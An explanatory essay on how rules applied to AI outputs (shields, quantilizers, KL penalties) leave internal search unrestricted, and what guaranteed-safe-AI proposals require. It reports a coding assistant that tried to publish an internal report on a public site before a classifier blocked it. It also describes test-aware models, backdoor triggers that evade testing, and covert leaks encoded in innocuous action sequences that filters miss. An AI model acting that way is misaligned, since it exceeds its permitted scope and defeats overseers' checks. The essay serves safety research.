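# Why restricting a neural network's output does not restrict its internal search, and what this means for safety rules on actions

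## Rules on outputs and computation inside the network

A neural network is a mathematical function that takes an input, such as a stretch of text, and returns an output, such as a prediction of the next word. Training sets the network's weights, the very large number of adjustable numbers in the function. Many AI safety proposals set rules on the output. For example, the system may not delete certain files, may not stray far from what a person would do, or loses reward in training whenever it produces an insult. Such a rule, called an action-level constraint, applies to what the network outputs, not to how the network computes it. Some researchers worry that a network may search internally, forming and comparing plans before it produces an output, and that rules on outputs do not restrict this search.

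Between input and output lie layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies it by weights, applies a simple fixed function and passes the new list on. In its plainest form, a network with input x and L layers computes

h₁ = φ(W₁x), h₂ = φ(W₂h₁), …, y = W_L h_(L−1)

where the W's are the weights, φ is the fixed function and y is the output. The intermediate lists h are the network's activations. If there is a search, it happens there.

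When a network controls something, such as a robot, a web browser or its side of a conversation, its output selects an action. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains systems by reward, a system receives an observation s and takes an action a at each step. Its policy maps observations to actions and is often written π(a | s), the probability of action a given observation s. The policy does not specify how the system computes this mapping. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that such functions can be written as lookup tables when the numbers of states and actions are finite.

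### Where a rule on actions can sit

The most direct way to apply a rule is to check the network's actions as the system runs, before they affect the world. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) formalises this check as a shield, a program outside the network that blocks or replaces any action its model of the world marks as unsafe. Engineers write the safety requirement in a formal logic (for example, the level in a water tank must never fall below one litre) and add a coarse model of how the environment responds. An algorithm uses both to work out in advance which actions allow the system to keep meeting the requirement. The shield can then either give the network a list of safe actions to choose from or let it choose freely and correct only the unsafe choices. The guarantees depend on the network's inputs and outputs "rather than its inner working",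 which Alshiekh and colleagues consider an advantage because nobody has to understand the network.

Looser checks of the same type are in everyday use. In August 2026 Anthropic made one the default for most subscribers to its programming assistant, Claude Code. A classifier reviews each command and blocks those that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case inside the company in which an upload to an internal drive failed and the assistant next tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. The classifier blocked it. A block like this removes one action, but the computation that proposed it keeps running and can propose another.

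A rule can instead limit how far a system departs from a base policy, which is some standard of normal behaviour. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed one such limit, the quantilizer, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes. A quantilizer starts with the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely a person is to take them. It ranks them by estimated value, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one at random according to the same weights. With q = 0.1, no action becomes more than ten times as likely as it was under the base policy. A bizarre plan that a person would try one time in a million is therefore chosen at most one time in a hundred thousand, even if it ranks first.

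Developers of language models use a softer limit, the KL penalty. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out the objective. Writing b for the base model, training looks for the policy q that maximizes

J(q) = E[r(y)] − β · KL(q ‖ b), where KL(q ‖ b) = Σ q(y) log( q(y) / b(y) )

Here r(y) is the reward for response y, the average E runs over responses drawn from q, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the base model gives some response one time in a thousand. A policy that always gives that response has a KL of log 1000, about 6.9. With β = 0.1, the response's reward must exceed the base model's average by about 0.69 for this policy to score higher than the base model. With β = 0, the score depends only on the reward.

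Finally, developers can restrict outputs through the training signal. They score the system's outputs, give forbidden ones a negative reward, and let the learning algorithm make them rarer. (The KL penalty also works through training, so it belongs in both categories.) Unlike a shield, a training penalty changes the weights, and with them the activations. But the score depends only on the output, so if two settings of the weights produce the same acceptable outputs, the penalty does not favour either one.

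### What counts as search

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines a system as an optimizer if it is "internally searching through a search space" of possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". Much of the later writing on this subject starts from this definition.

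That definition concerns a system's internal parts (a set of candidates, a way of scoring them and a stored objective), not the results it produces. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle without running any search, because the person who designed it did the searching. Similarly, most image classifiers have low error rates because a training procedure searched through possible weights, and the finished classifier need not search through anything.

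Hubinger and colleagues distinguish two senses of "objective". In the first sense, any system has one, because an observer can work out some objective for which its behaviour would be ideal. For a bottle cap, this objective merely restates how the cap behaves. A network that searches also has a learned objective, which they call a "mesa-objective". This is the criterion its search uses to rank options. No programmer writes it. Training produces it because it gave good results on the training examples, and it can differ from the objective that the developers used for training.

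A definition of internal search that requires an explicitly stored objective is hard to apply, because nobody knows in advance what such an objective would look like in a trained network. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) uses a test that doesn't require one, under which an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts under their influence. In this more workable sense, internal search is computation inside a network that forms several candidate plans or outputs, evaluates them, and uses the results to determine what the network does.

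Some cases are still borderline. NicholasKees and janus (2022), in *Searching for Search*, point out that people rarely search by listing complete solutions. A chess player may look for threats that any good plan has to deal with, and a network that did something similar would contain no candidate moves for an investigator to find. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* compares current networks to a grandmaster with one second to choose a move. The grandmaster probably runs no elaborate tree search in that second, but relies on intuitions that come from years of slower searching. If that comparison is right, search is a matter of degree, and the question of whether a network searches will often have no yes-or-no answer.

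### One maze, two programs

In a clear-cut toy case, a robot is in a three-by-three grid of squares with a pillar on the middle one. The columns are A, B and C from left to right, and the rows are 1, 2 and 3 from bottom to top. The robot starts in the bottom left corner, A1, and its charger is in the top left corner, A3. The robot can reach the charger in two moves by going straight up, or in six by going the long way around the pillar.

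Two programs can drive this robot. Each receives the robot's square and a list of the walls, and each returns one move. The table program holds seven stored moves, one for every free square except the charger's, and ignores the list of walls. The search program stores no moves. It marks the squares one step from the robot, then the squares one step from those, and continues until it reaches the charger. It then returns the first step of the shortest route it has found. (C1 is four moves from the charger either way round; let the program go left there.)

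Whoever filled in the table may well have run a search from each square beforehand. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes background planning, which improves an agent while it is not interacting with the world, from decision-time planning, which happens as it acts. The table program benefits from background planning but does no planning as it acts.

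| Robot's square | Table program | Search program | Search program after a wall goes up between A2 and A3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 (start) | up | up | right |
| A2 | up | up | down |
| B1 | left | left | right |
| C1 | left | left | up |
| C2 | up | up | up |
| C3 | left | left | left |
| B3 | left | left | left |

In the original room the programs return the same move on every square. Call them f and g, and let R be any rule that takes a situation x and a move and returns a verdict. Since f(x) = g(x) in every situation, R(x, f(x)) = R(x, g(x)). A shield blocks both programs or neither. Both lie at the same distance from any base policy, because that distance depends only on the probabilities of the moves. A training penalty costs both the same. Making R stricter or cleverer does not help. (A stopwatch might, since searching takes longer than looking up a move, but then the rule is no longer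 about moves.)

If a wall is added between A2 and A3, the table program moves the robot from A1 to A2 and then keeps driving it into the wall until the battery runs out. The search program turns right immediately from A1 and reaches the charger in six moves. The two programs still give the same move on three of the seven squares, so a tester who added the wall but started the robot at C2 would see no difference between them.

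Suppose also that C2 has a wet floor and the developers want to keep the robot off it. In the original room, with every run starting at A1, neither program goes near C2, so a training penalty for entering it never applies. Once the wall is up, the search program's only route from A1 crosses C2, and whether the robot takes it depends on where the rule is applied. The training penalty has had no effect, so it does not stop the robot. A run-time check still stops the robot at the edge of C2, because it applies to each new move. A limit on departures from the base policy, with the table program as the base, gives moving right from A1 zero probability, so the robot stays off C2 but gets stuck at A2.

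Psychologists devised this kind of test for rats. In the 1940s, Edward Tolman blocked a familiar path to a reward to see whether the animals would take a shortcut they had never used. Success would suggest that they had a mental map. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* (Dolan and Dayan, 2013) explains that such a map lets an animal find its best action by mental search instead of habit. The meta-analysis *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on* found that the rat result replicates poorly, but the reasoning holds up better for programs. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* (Russek, Momennejad and colleagues, 2017) analysed simulated mazes in which a barrier appears after learning. An agent that relies on stored values cannot choose the detour until it has had more experience, while one that recomputes values from a model of the maze changes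 course immediately.

They also studied algorithms in between, including one that stores, for each location, how often the agent can expect to visit every other location later. It adapts immediately when the reward changes but fails when a barrier blocks the way. Variants that replay old experience between moves can handle more kinds of change. So flexible behaviour is evidence of search, sometimes good evidence, but a method that needs less computation can pass some of the same tests.

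### Three claims

The statement that internal search defeats rules on actions usually bundles together a logical claim, an empirical claim and a practical one.

Outputs do not logically determine the algorithm that produced them. The maze shows this for one pair of programs. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block argued more generally, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, that two systems could be exactly alike in actual and potential behaviour and still process information differently. His best-known example is a machine that holds a conversation by looking up each reply in an astronomically large table.

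*Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that for every recurrent network, meaning one whose activations feed back into it, and any chosen time horizon, there is a network without feedback that gives the same outputs for the same inputs. No number of input-output trials at that horizon can distinguish the two networks. In the paper's worked example, recording from a single unit inside the network distinguishes them with odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

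Ordinary training also produces such differences. He and colleagues trained thirty recurrent networks to track whether a sequence contained an odd or even number of ones, and all thirty reached perfect accuracy. The smallest group of units that carried the answer had two members in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one. This result is not specific to search, but it shows that perfect behaviour on a task does not determine the mechanism behind it.

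Restricting a network's output does not restrict its internal search. This matters for safety because no test covers every input, and the algorithm determines the network's output on the untested ones. If two programs gave the same output on every input they would ever receive, the difference between their algorithms would not matter, since a rule that made one safe to run would also make the other safe.

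The claim that training produces internal search is empirical. Logic cannot establish it, because a network that looks up answers in a table could have the same training record as one that searches. One reason to expect search is that a short program can replace a very long table. NicholasKees and janus also give reasons for doubt: searching takes more computation than recalling an answer, and a transformer, the design behind most language models, can run only a fixed number of steps in series for each prediction. It might instead use many rules of thumb. In 2019 Hubinger and colleagues called the conditions under which training finds a searching network very poorly understood. Since then Bush and colleagues have found plans forming inside a network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban. Researchers still dispute how common such search is, how far ahead it reaches, and which learned objectives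 guide it.

The claim that rules on actions fail because they leave internal search unrestricted needs more support than it usually gets. In the wet-floor example, the search program searched beyond everything its training had covered, but a simple run-time check still stopped it. For a check to fail, the search has to reach a harmful action that the check permits, perhaps because the check's author never thought of that action or because the check relies on a wrong model of the world. A network that does no search can also produce such an action as a learned response. Hubinger and colleagues leave open whether search is necessary or sufficient for a network to pursue an unsafe objective coherently.

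One can therefore accept the logical and empirical claims and still think a good enough shield will do, or distrust shields without believing that networks search. Search adds to the problem by supplying alternatives. If a check blocks one route, a system that searches can return the next best, which may be safe or may be one that the check allows by mistake. Anthropic reports that after a block, Claude Code usually finds a safer way to proceed or asks the user.

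## The case that checking every action is enough

The plans a network compares internally can affect the world only through its output. So if a check blocks every output that could lead to harm, the network cannot do harm, whatever it computes inside. Engineers rely on the same reasoning when they install a fuse, which protects a house's wiring regardless of what people plug in.

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) make the most ambitious version of this case for AI in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They want safety guarantees that hold "even if the AI system remains uninterpretable". They point out that the rules of chess are much simpler than a policy that plays chess well. A referee who knows only the rules can stop every illegal move a grandmaster tries to make. If the world is like chess in this respect, describing what an AI system's actions do will be easier than understanding how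 the system picks them. Dalrymple and colleagues grant that this may be true in some fields but not in others.

The argument also applies to a system that detects when it is being tested and behaves well only then. Good test results would be poor evidence of how such a system behaves later, but a check on every action keeps working after the tests are over.

The check should happen as close to the action as possible. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) compares a guard, which examines a program before it runs, with a monitor, which sees each action of the running program and can stop it. No guard can correctly sort all programs into those that would at some point delete a certain file and those that would not, because that would require solving the halting problem (determining whether a given program ever stops), which no algorithm can do in general. The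 monitor doesn't need to make this prediction, because it can wait until the program is about to delete the file and stop it then.

### Working out which actions to allow

Many harms can only be prevented well before they would happen. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff, which has to slow down long before the edge. Their shield therefore takes into account what could happen after each action. Engineers build it in four steps.

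1. They convert the safety requirement, called the specification, into an automaton. This is a simple machine that follows the sequence of events and enters an error state as soon as the sequence breaks the specification.
2. They make sure that their coarse model of the environment includes everything the real environment might do after each action.
3. An algorithm turns the automaton and the model into a game. On each turn the environment makes any move the model permits, and the system answers with an action. The system loses if the automaton ever reaches its error state. The algorithm removes every state from which the environment can force a loss, and what remains is the winning region, the set of states from which the system can stay safe forever.
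4. In each state of the winning region, the shield allows exactly those actions that are certain to lead to another state in the region.

Alshiekh and colleagues describe a water tank that holds 100 litres. Its valve lets in up to two litres a second when open, and must keep each setting for at least three seconds. Up to six litres can therefore flow in before the valve can close, so the shield forbids opening it when the level is above 93. The algorithm, not an engineer, derived that limit from a game with 602 states.

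They also prove that the shield blocks no more than necessary. It forbids an action only if that action could lead to a violation in some environment consistent with the model and everything observed so far.

Checking every action does not make the network itself safe. When a shield replaces an unsafe action during training, developers can credit the network with the reward that the safe replacement earned. Training then does not discourage the network from proposing the unsafe action, and Alshiekh and colleagues note that the shield has to stay on afterward. This is acceptable on the safety-engineering view because the guarantee always covered the network and the shield together.

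### A cart and a cliff

A cart runs along a track towards a cliff that starts at position 10. At each step a policy picks a speed change of −1, 0 or +1, and the cart then moves forward by its new speed. It cannot reverse. The specification is that the cart never reaches position 10.

If the cart has speed v and brakes as hard as it can, its next speeds are v − 1, v − 2 and so on down to zero. Before it stops it covers a distance of

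(v − 1) + (v − 2) + … + 1 = v(v − 1)/2

From position x, it can therefore still stop in time exactly when

x + v(v − 1)/2 ≤ 9

The left side is the cart's stopping point, the position where it comes to rest if it brakes from now on. The states that satisfy the inequality make up the winning region. The shield allows a speed change only if it keeps the stopping point at 9 or less.

| Position | Speed | Stopping point if it brakes | If it holds its speed | If it accelerates | The shield allows |
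|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 | anything |
| 5 | 3 | 8 | 11 | 15 | braking |
| 7 | 2 | 8 | 10 | 13 | braking |
| 8 | 1 | 8 | 9 | 11 | braking or holding |
| 9 | 1 | 9 | 10 | 12 | braking |

In a safe state, the shield can always allow at least one action, because braking doesn't change the cart's stopping point and a cart at rest can stay put. Every action the shield allows leads to another safe state, so a cart that starts in a safe state never reaches the cliff.

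The policy does not appear in this proof. At position 5 with speed 3, the shield allows only braking, even if the policy searches a thousand moves ahead.

Suppose that the real brake acts one step late, and the engineers do not know it. At position 5 with speed 3, the shield applies the brake, but the cart continues at speed 3 to position 8. Its speed then drops to 2, and it goes over the edge at 10. The mathematics was correct, but the model of the cart left out the delay. If the model had included it, a cart not already braking would have had to satisfy x + v(v + 1)/2 ≤ 9, and the shield would never have let the cart reach position 5 at speed 3.

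Alshiekh and colleagues require a shield to work only in environments that fit its model. In their game, the system therefore wins automatically as soon as the environment does something the model rules out, and from then on the shield allows every action.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues propose to extend this method from carts and water tanks to AI systems in general. Their "guaranteed safe AI" has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world, and how uncertain that description is. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof that the system, or a particular output, meets the specification according to the world model. When a full proof is not feasible, the verifier can instead give an upper limit on the probability of a violation. The system's outputs take effect only after the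 verifier has approved them.

They compare AI safety to civil engineering. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. They think AI safety still relies too much on trial and error. They mention that ChatGPT was evaluated for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release.

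One scale for verifiers runs from level 0, which gives no numerical guarantee, to level 10, a proof short enough for people to read. A standard set of tests is at level 2. Automated attempts to provoke failures, which adjust each input to the system's last response, are at level 4. Strong guarantees begin at level 8, where a formula shows how much of the space of possible situations the verifier has not yet covered. On a similar scale for world models, a trained simulator that nobody can interpret ranks near the bottom, well below causal models that human experts have fully audited.

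Producing proofs at this standard is slow, specialised work even for small programs. Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI to do most of it. Checking a proof is easy, and a proof checker can be written in a few hundred lines of code. People would then have to trust the checker, the world model and the specification, but not the AI that wrote the proof.

An obvious objection is that the world is too complicated to model. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty, and that every safety method makes assumptions about the world, usually without writing them down. They also argue that the most worrying scenarios involve an AI that carries out complicated plans reliably, and that if an AI can predict the world that well, sufficiently accurate models must be possible. But this last argument suggests only that an accurate model could exist inside the AI, perhaps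 in a form that nobody can read, and the verifier needs one that people can audit.

### What the guarantee needs

The guarantee holds only if the world model is correct, the specification captures the harm, and the check covers every channel through which the system can affect the world.

Small errors in the world model add up over time. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple bound. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then a policy that is provably safe in the model will be safe in the real world for n steps with probability at least

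(1 − ε)ⁿ

With an error rate of one in a million, a thousand steps are safe with a probability of at least 99.9%. With an error rate of one in a thousand, that guarantee falls to about 37%. The bound also assumes that ε is right for the states the policy visits. The late brake would never affect a cart that moves at speed 1 and stops well short of the edge, but it matters a great deal for a policy that drives as fast as the shield permits, as policies that score well on speed will tend to do.

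Part of the remedy is to keep checking the world model while the system runs. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a monitor that looks for signs that the model is wrong, and a simpler backup controller that can take over, since switching off the controller of a moving car would be dangerous. For the cart, such a monitor might come too late. If the mismatch first shows up at position 8 and speed 3, a backup controller with the same brake can no longer prevent the fall. A trial stop at the start of the track would have revealed the problem. Another approach is to learn the model from data, as in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026). (An MDP, or Markov decision process, gives the probability of each possible next state after each action.) Engineers then don't have to write the model by hand, but the guarantee is only as good as the learned model.

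The specification can fail even if the model is perfect. The cart's shield keeps it away from the cliff but would let it run over a person standing at position 4. That is easy to fix, because "do not hit anyone" is a statement about positions. It is much harder to specify that a chatbot must never give harmful advice, because whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the person who follows it, and people disagree about borderline cases. Engineers can use a stand-in that is easier to measure, but Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a stand-in that tracks harm well in normal situations may stop doing so once a system optimizes against it. The chess referee has the same problem, because knowing the rules is enough to stop illegal moves but not to stop the grandmaster from winning, even if losing is the harm to be prevented.

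They do suggest making the task easier by specifying the whole system instead of its parts. Nobody can formally define what it means for a car's vision software to recognise every pedestrian correctly, but it is much more feasible to formalise the requirement that the car must not collide with anything.

Finally, "output" has to mean every effect the system has, including those its designers did not intend as outputs. Attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware that the proofs did not cover. To address this, Dalrymple and colleagues propose extending verification to the chips and sensors, with hardware designed to reveal tampering.

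People who read a system's outputs are also a channel through which it can affect the world, since a recommendation has an effect only when someone acts on it. Because no one can predict human behaviour precisely, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the world model should list a range of things a person might do, and that the verifier should approve an output only if it is safe for all of them. This is sound but can be very restrictive. If the range includes doing whatever the text suggests, few interesting texts will pass.

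### Narrow outputs over many steps

One might hope to avoid these difficulties by giving the system very few possible actions. A robot that can only go up, down, left or right seems easy to supervise. Over 100 steps, however, it can produce

4¹⁰⁰ = 2²⁰⁰ ≈ 1.6 × 10⁶⁰

different sequences of moves. That is 200 bits of information, enough to spell out any message of 25 characters to someone who is watching and knows the code.

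A large number of possible action sequences does not by itself make a shield fail. The cart has 3¹⁰⁰ possible sequences of speed changes over 100 steps, and the short proof above covers all of them because the danger depends only on the cart's current position and speed. The number matters when the harm lies in the pattern of actions. If the robot is leaking a password through its route, each move is harmless by itself, so a shield that tracks only the robot's position cannot detect the leak.

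In principle, a perfect check on the whole route still exists. Amer and colleagues observe that exact enforcement is possible when outputs have a maximum length, because the forbidden outputs can then be listed in full. But a computer that examined a billion routes per second would need about 5 × 10⁴³ years to examine them all, so the practical question is what a fast check can catch.

Real filters have to be fast. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) describes the usual arrangement as a powerful, untrusted model between filters that must accept or reject text after a fairly shallow analysis, while the model may reason at much greater length. Giving the filters more computing time would narrow this gap but not always close it. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that, under standard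 cryptographic assumptions, there are settings where no efficient filter can tell a model's harmful outputs from harmless ones. They conclude that safety cannot come from filters outside the model.

### Blocking whatever the shield cannot verify

A defender of shields can accept the theorem but reject the conclusion, because a shield doesn't have to recognise harmful outputs. It can let through only the outputs it can verify as safe. The system that produces an output must then supply the proof that it is safe, so the heavy computation is done by the system, which has the computing power for it. If a harmful output looks exactly like a harmless one, the shield blocks both, because neither comes with a proof.

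This reply works, but it makes the system less useful, since the shield also blocks harmless outputs that nobody can verify. In the setting of Ball and colleagues' theorem, an efficient filter that stopped all the harmful outputs would also have to stop nearly all the harmless ones. Amer and colleagues prove a related result that does not depend on computing time. Suppose a model can produce any finite text, and no algorithm can decide in every case whether a text breaks the policy. Then any guard that blocks every forbidden text also blocks infinitely many permitted ones. They add that this does not show how often a guard would err in ordinary use, and the rate could be low.

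Blocking is not always the safe choice either. Amer and colleagues point out that the blocked material may include a warning about a danger or the remedy for it. A shield that holds the cart at position 0 forever meets its specification, but it could cause harm if the cart is carrying medicine.

How much a shield reduces a system's usefulness varies by task. Dalrymple and colleagues list near-term applications in which the reduction should be small, such as a DNA synthesizer that provably cannot make certain pathogens, or a computer that provably rejects any login without the right credentials. In these cases a precise rule covers most of what people care about. A general assistant that drafts business plans is at the other extreme, and its developers may prefer quantilizers or KL penalties, which limit departures from normal behaviour without requiring a proof that each plan is safe.

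### Safeguarded AI in 2026

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has been trying to put guaranteed safe AI into practice since 2024, in a £59 million programme that Dalrymple originally directed. The plan was to build a "gatekeeper" AI. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* funding pages list energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications as possible uses. Successful demonstrations were meant to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind such a gatekeeper.

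ARIA changed that plan in late 2025, when it cancelled an £18 million project to develop the machine learning that the gatekeeper needed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that frontier models had improved faster than expected and would probably acquire many of the necessary skills without the programme's help. ARIA moved the money to tools for writing and checking proofs. Nora Ammann, who has since taken over as director, gave a second reason in the revised programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), writing that timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow had become less likely.

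ARIA had also assumed that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, but it now considers that assumption false. This is a problem for any scheme that relies on checking outputs, because even a gatekeeper whose mathematics is flawless cannot protect people from a model that runs without it.

The programme now concentrates on cybersecurity and will end in late 2027. ARIA is spending £22 million on eight projects that test whether AI can help produce proofs for widely used software and hardware, including code on millions of Android devices. One aim is to contain AI agents. In an earlier American defence programme, HACMS, formally verified software withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, even on a helicopter with a crew. Such a proof holds for the finished program no matter which network wrote it, but it does not cover anything else the network does.

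## The case for limiting how strongly actions are optimized

Engineers can build a shield only if they can specify the harm in advance. Nobody can list every harm a general assistant might do, so some researchers have looked for a limit that works without such a list. They observe that an objective that works well in ordinary use often fails when a system optimizes it to an extreme. If most serious harm arises this way, developers can prevent much of it, including harms they never thought of, by capping how strongly the system optimizes when it chooses an action.

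*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) gives examples from games and simulations. A system trained to maximize its score in the boat-racing game Coastrunners kept circling to hit the same boost and never finished the race. Simulated creatures that evolved to walk fast grew large legs and fell over. A high score normally goes with good racing, and speed with walking, but neither correlation held at the extremes. MIRI gives a more harmful example, a trading system that crashes the market because its objective covers only profit.

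People rarely try such strategies, so a system that chose among actions a person might take, and favoured the better ones only to a limited degree, would rarely try them either.

### How a quantilizer works

Suppose a company asks an AI system to cut a building's energy bill. The base policy is what a building manager would do, and the system estimates how much each action would save.

| Action | Base policy | Estimated saving | Maximizer | Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | Quantilizer, q = 0.001 |
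|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Turn down the heating at night | 40% | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Replace the boiler | 9.99% | 25% | 0% | 99.9% | 90% |
| Tamper with the meter | 0.01% | 100% | 100% | 0.1% | 10% |

Taylor's quantilizer keeps the best actions, up to a share q of the base policy's probability, and divides their probabilities by q so that they add up to one. (If an action straddles the cutoff, only the part above it counts.) Writing b(a) for the base policy's probability of action a, and Q(a) for the quantilizer's, this gives

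Q(a) ≤ b(a)/q

Now let c(a) be the cost of each action, measured in any way that never makes it negative. The quantilizer's expected cost is

Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ Σ b(a)c(a)/q = (1/q) × the base policy's expected cost

The derivation assumes nothing else about the harm an action does, so the bound covers harms that nobody has thought of, and it holds no matter how bad the estimates are. In the example, nobody told the system that meter tampering is a crime. The maximizer tampers every time, while the quantilizer with q = 0.1 tampers one time in a thousand and still achieves most of the legitimate saving.

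A quantilizer achieves the highest estimated value of any rule with the same guarantee. All the harm might come from a single action, so a rule that keeps the guarantee however harm is distributed can't make any action more than 1/q times as likely as before. A quantilizer maximizes estimated value under that cap by raising the probability of the best actions to the cap and dropping the rest.

Satisficing is an older idea, in which a system accepts any result above some threshold. One objection is that building a maximizer can be a very effective way to pass the threshold. MIRI argues that a quantilizer would rarely hand a task over to a maximizer, because a person would rarely do so.

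### When ordinary actions have high stakes

The bound is relative to the base policy, and Taylor found that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to turn out either very well or very badly. Suppose a base policy does a lot of harm in some cases and even more good in others. A quantilizer can multiply the harm by 1/q, and it may lose all of the good if its estimates don't track that good.

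Carey worked out when this matters. If the estimates can be far too high but only slightly too low, a quantilizer has the best guaranteed performance. If they can also be far too low, plain imitation of the base policy has a better guarantee. (When the estimates can be far too low but only slightly too high, the best guarantee comes from either imitation or full maximization.)

Carey also tested quantilizers in three games with misleading scores. In one, a simulated one-legged robot was supposed to hop forward, but its score measured how far it leaned. Carey trained networks to imitate the top-scoring fraction of several hundred to several thousand recorded human attempts. In all three games, these quantilizers beat a system trained to maximize the misleading score. The quantilizer with q = 0.01 also clearly beat plain imitation in the hopping game, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than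 imitation in the other two. One of those was a pinball game, the only game where the theory gave a guarantee. Carey notes that the networks learned from a limited sample of human play and only approximated a true quantilizer.

### Plans with many steps

Taylor also found that quantilizers behave poorly when they make repeated decisions. With q = 0.1, each decision can make an action ten times as likely. If a system applies the rule separately at each of ten steps, it can make a particular sequence of actions

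10 × 10 × … × 10 = 10¹⁰

times as likely. Take a plan in which each step is something a person would do one time in ten. A person would carry out the whole plan one time in ten billion, but the step-by-step quantilizer could follow it with certainty.

This is not a problem if the harms at different steps are independent and add up, because the total expected harm is then at most 1/q times the base policy's total. It is a problem when actions cause harm in combination. For example, a trading system might buy or sell one share every minute, and each trade might look ordinary, while the sequence of trades encodes a program that another machine will run.

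Applying the rule once, to the whole plan, restores the factor of ten. But a system usually has to react to what happens along the way, so the plan has to be a policy that specifies a response to every possible situation. Sampling and ranking such policies is much harder than sampling and ranking single moves.

### When the base policy is a trained network

A quantilizer needs a base policy that a computer can sample from. Developers would probably train a network to imitate people, and a language model without reward training is an obvious candidate. They could then draw 100 answers from the model and keep the one with the highest estimated value. An answer must be drawn to be chosen, so this procedure makes any given answer at most 100 times as likely as it would be in a single draw.

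The quantilizer's bound doesn't depend on how the base policy produces its answers. The network may run an internal search, so that its ordinary answers are already optimized, perhaps towards a learned objective that nobody knows. The quantilizer treats these answers as normal behaviour and limits only the extra selection it adds. Its bound is therefore a multiple of the rate at which the network produces harmful answers, and that rate is unknown.

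Testers can try to measure that rate. Suppose they draw 10,000 answers and find no harmful ones. If each answer is harmful with probability p, the chance of this result is

(1 − p)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰

which falls below 5% once p exceeds about 0.0003. They can therefore say with 95% confidence that p is below 3 in 10,000. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 could multiply this by 100, which gives 3%. The true figure may be much lower, or zero, but the test cannot show that. To bring the limit down to one in a million with the same q, the testers would need about 300 million answers without a single harmful one, and they would have to recognise a harmful answer if they saw it.

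The calculation also assumes that the test prompts are like the ones the system will receive later. A network might behave well except when its input contains a rare trigger, such as a particular phrase. If the trigger occurs in one prompt in a million, 10,000 test prompts have only a 1% chance of including it. When it occurs, every answer the network gives might be harmful, leaving the quantilizer nothing safe to choose from.

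In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue that imitators are less of a worry because no human has ever gained total control over humanity. An imitator that did would be imitating people very badly, and training favours good imitation. They accept that a network may have to simulate human planning in order to predict people. But they argue that people plan somewhat lazily and for human ends, and that simulating a plan, such as one to send some emails, does not carry it out.

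They also consider a subroutine that has its own goal but goes along with imitation during training so that it can act on that goal later. Until then, its only useful job would be to pass on the predictions of another part of the network. "A rock could do that", they write, so training should remove the subroutine or put it to better use. They concede that this argument is not conclusive.

Even if the argument succeeds, it covers only human extinction. It does not rule out fraud, which a perfect imitator would commit as often as people do. Imitation also does not keep a system's abilities at a human level. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that developers train these networks on nearly all written text, not on one person's behaviour. An imitator with that breadth of knowledge, fast search and software tools could carry out more sophisticated plans than any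 human.

### What a KL penalty limits

A quantilizer caps how much more likely each action can become. The KL penalty is looser, because it adds up the logarithms of these increases, weighted by how often the new policy takes each action. Suppose the base policy causes some event one time in a million, and a new policy causes it half the time but otherwise behaves as before. The KL is

½ log(0.5 / 0.000001) + ½ log(0.5 / 0.999999) ≈ 6.56 − 0.35 ≈ 6.2

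The unit is the nat, which is used with natural logarithms. If the system's output is 1,000 tokens long (tokens are words or pieces of words), 6.2 nats is an average of about 0.006 per token. A developer who watched only the per-token average could easily miss the change.

A quantilizer with q = 0.1 has a KL divergence of at most log 10, or 2.3 nats, from its base distribution. It also keeps an event with a one-in-a-million chance under that distribution at or below one in 100,000. A policy limited only by the same KL bound can raise the probability of that event to about 20%.

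The KL penalty does have one strict property. An event with zero probability under the base policy also has zero probability under any policy with a finite KL from it. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that total variation distance, an obvious alternative, lacks this property. Total variation distance measures how much probability a policy moves from some behaviours to others. With a limit of 0.01 on this distance, a system could take the highest-scoring action 1% of the time even if the base policy never takes it.

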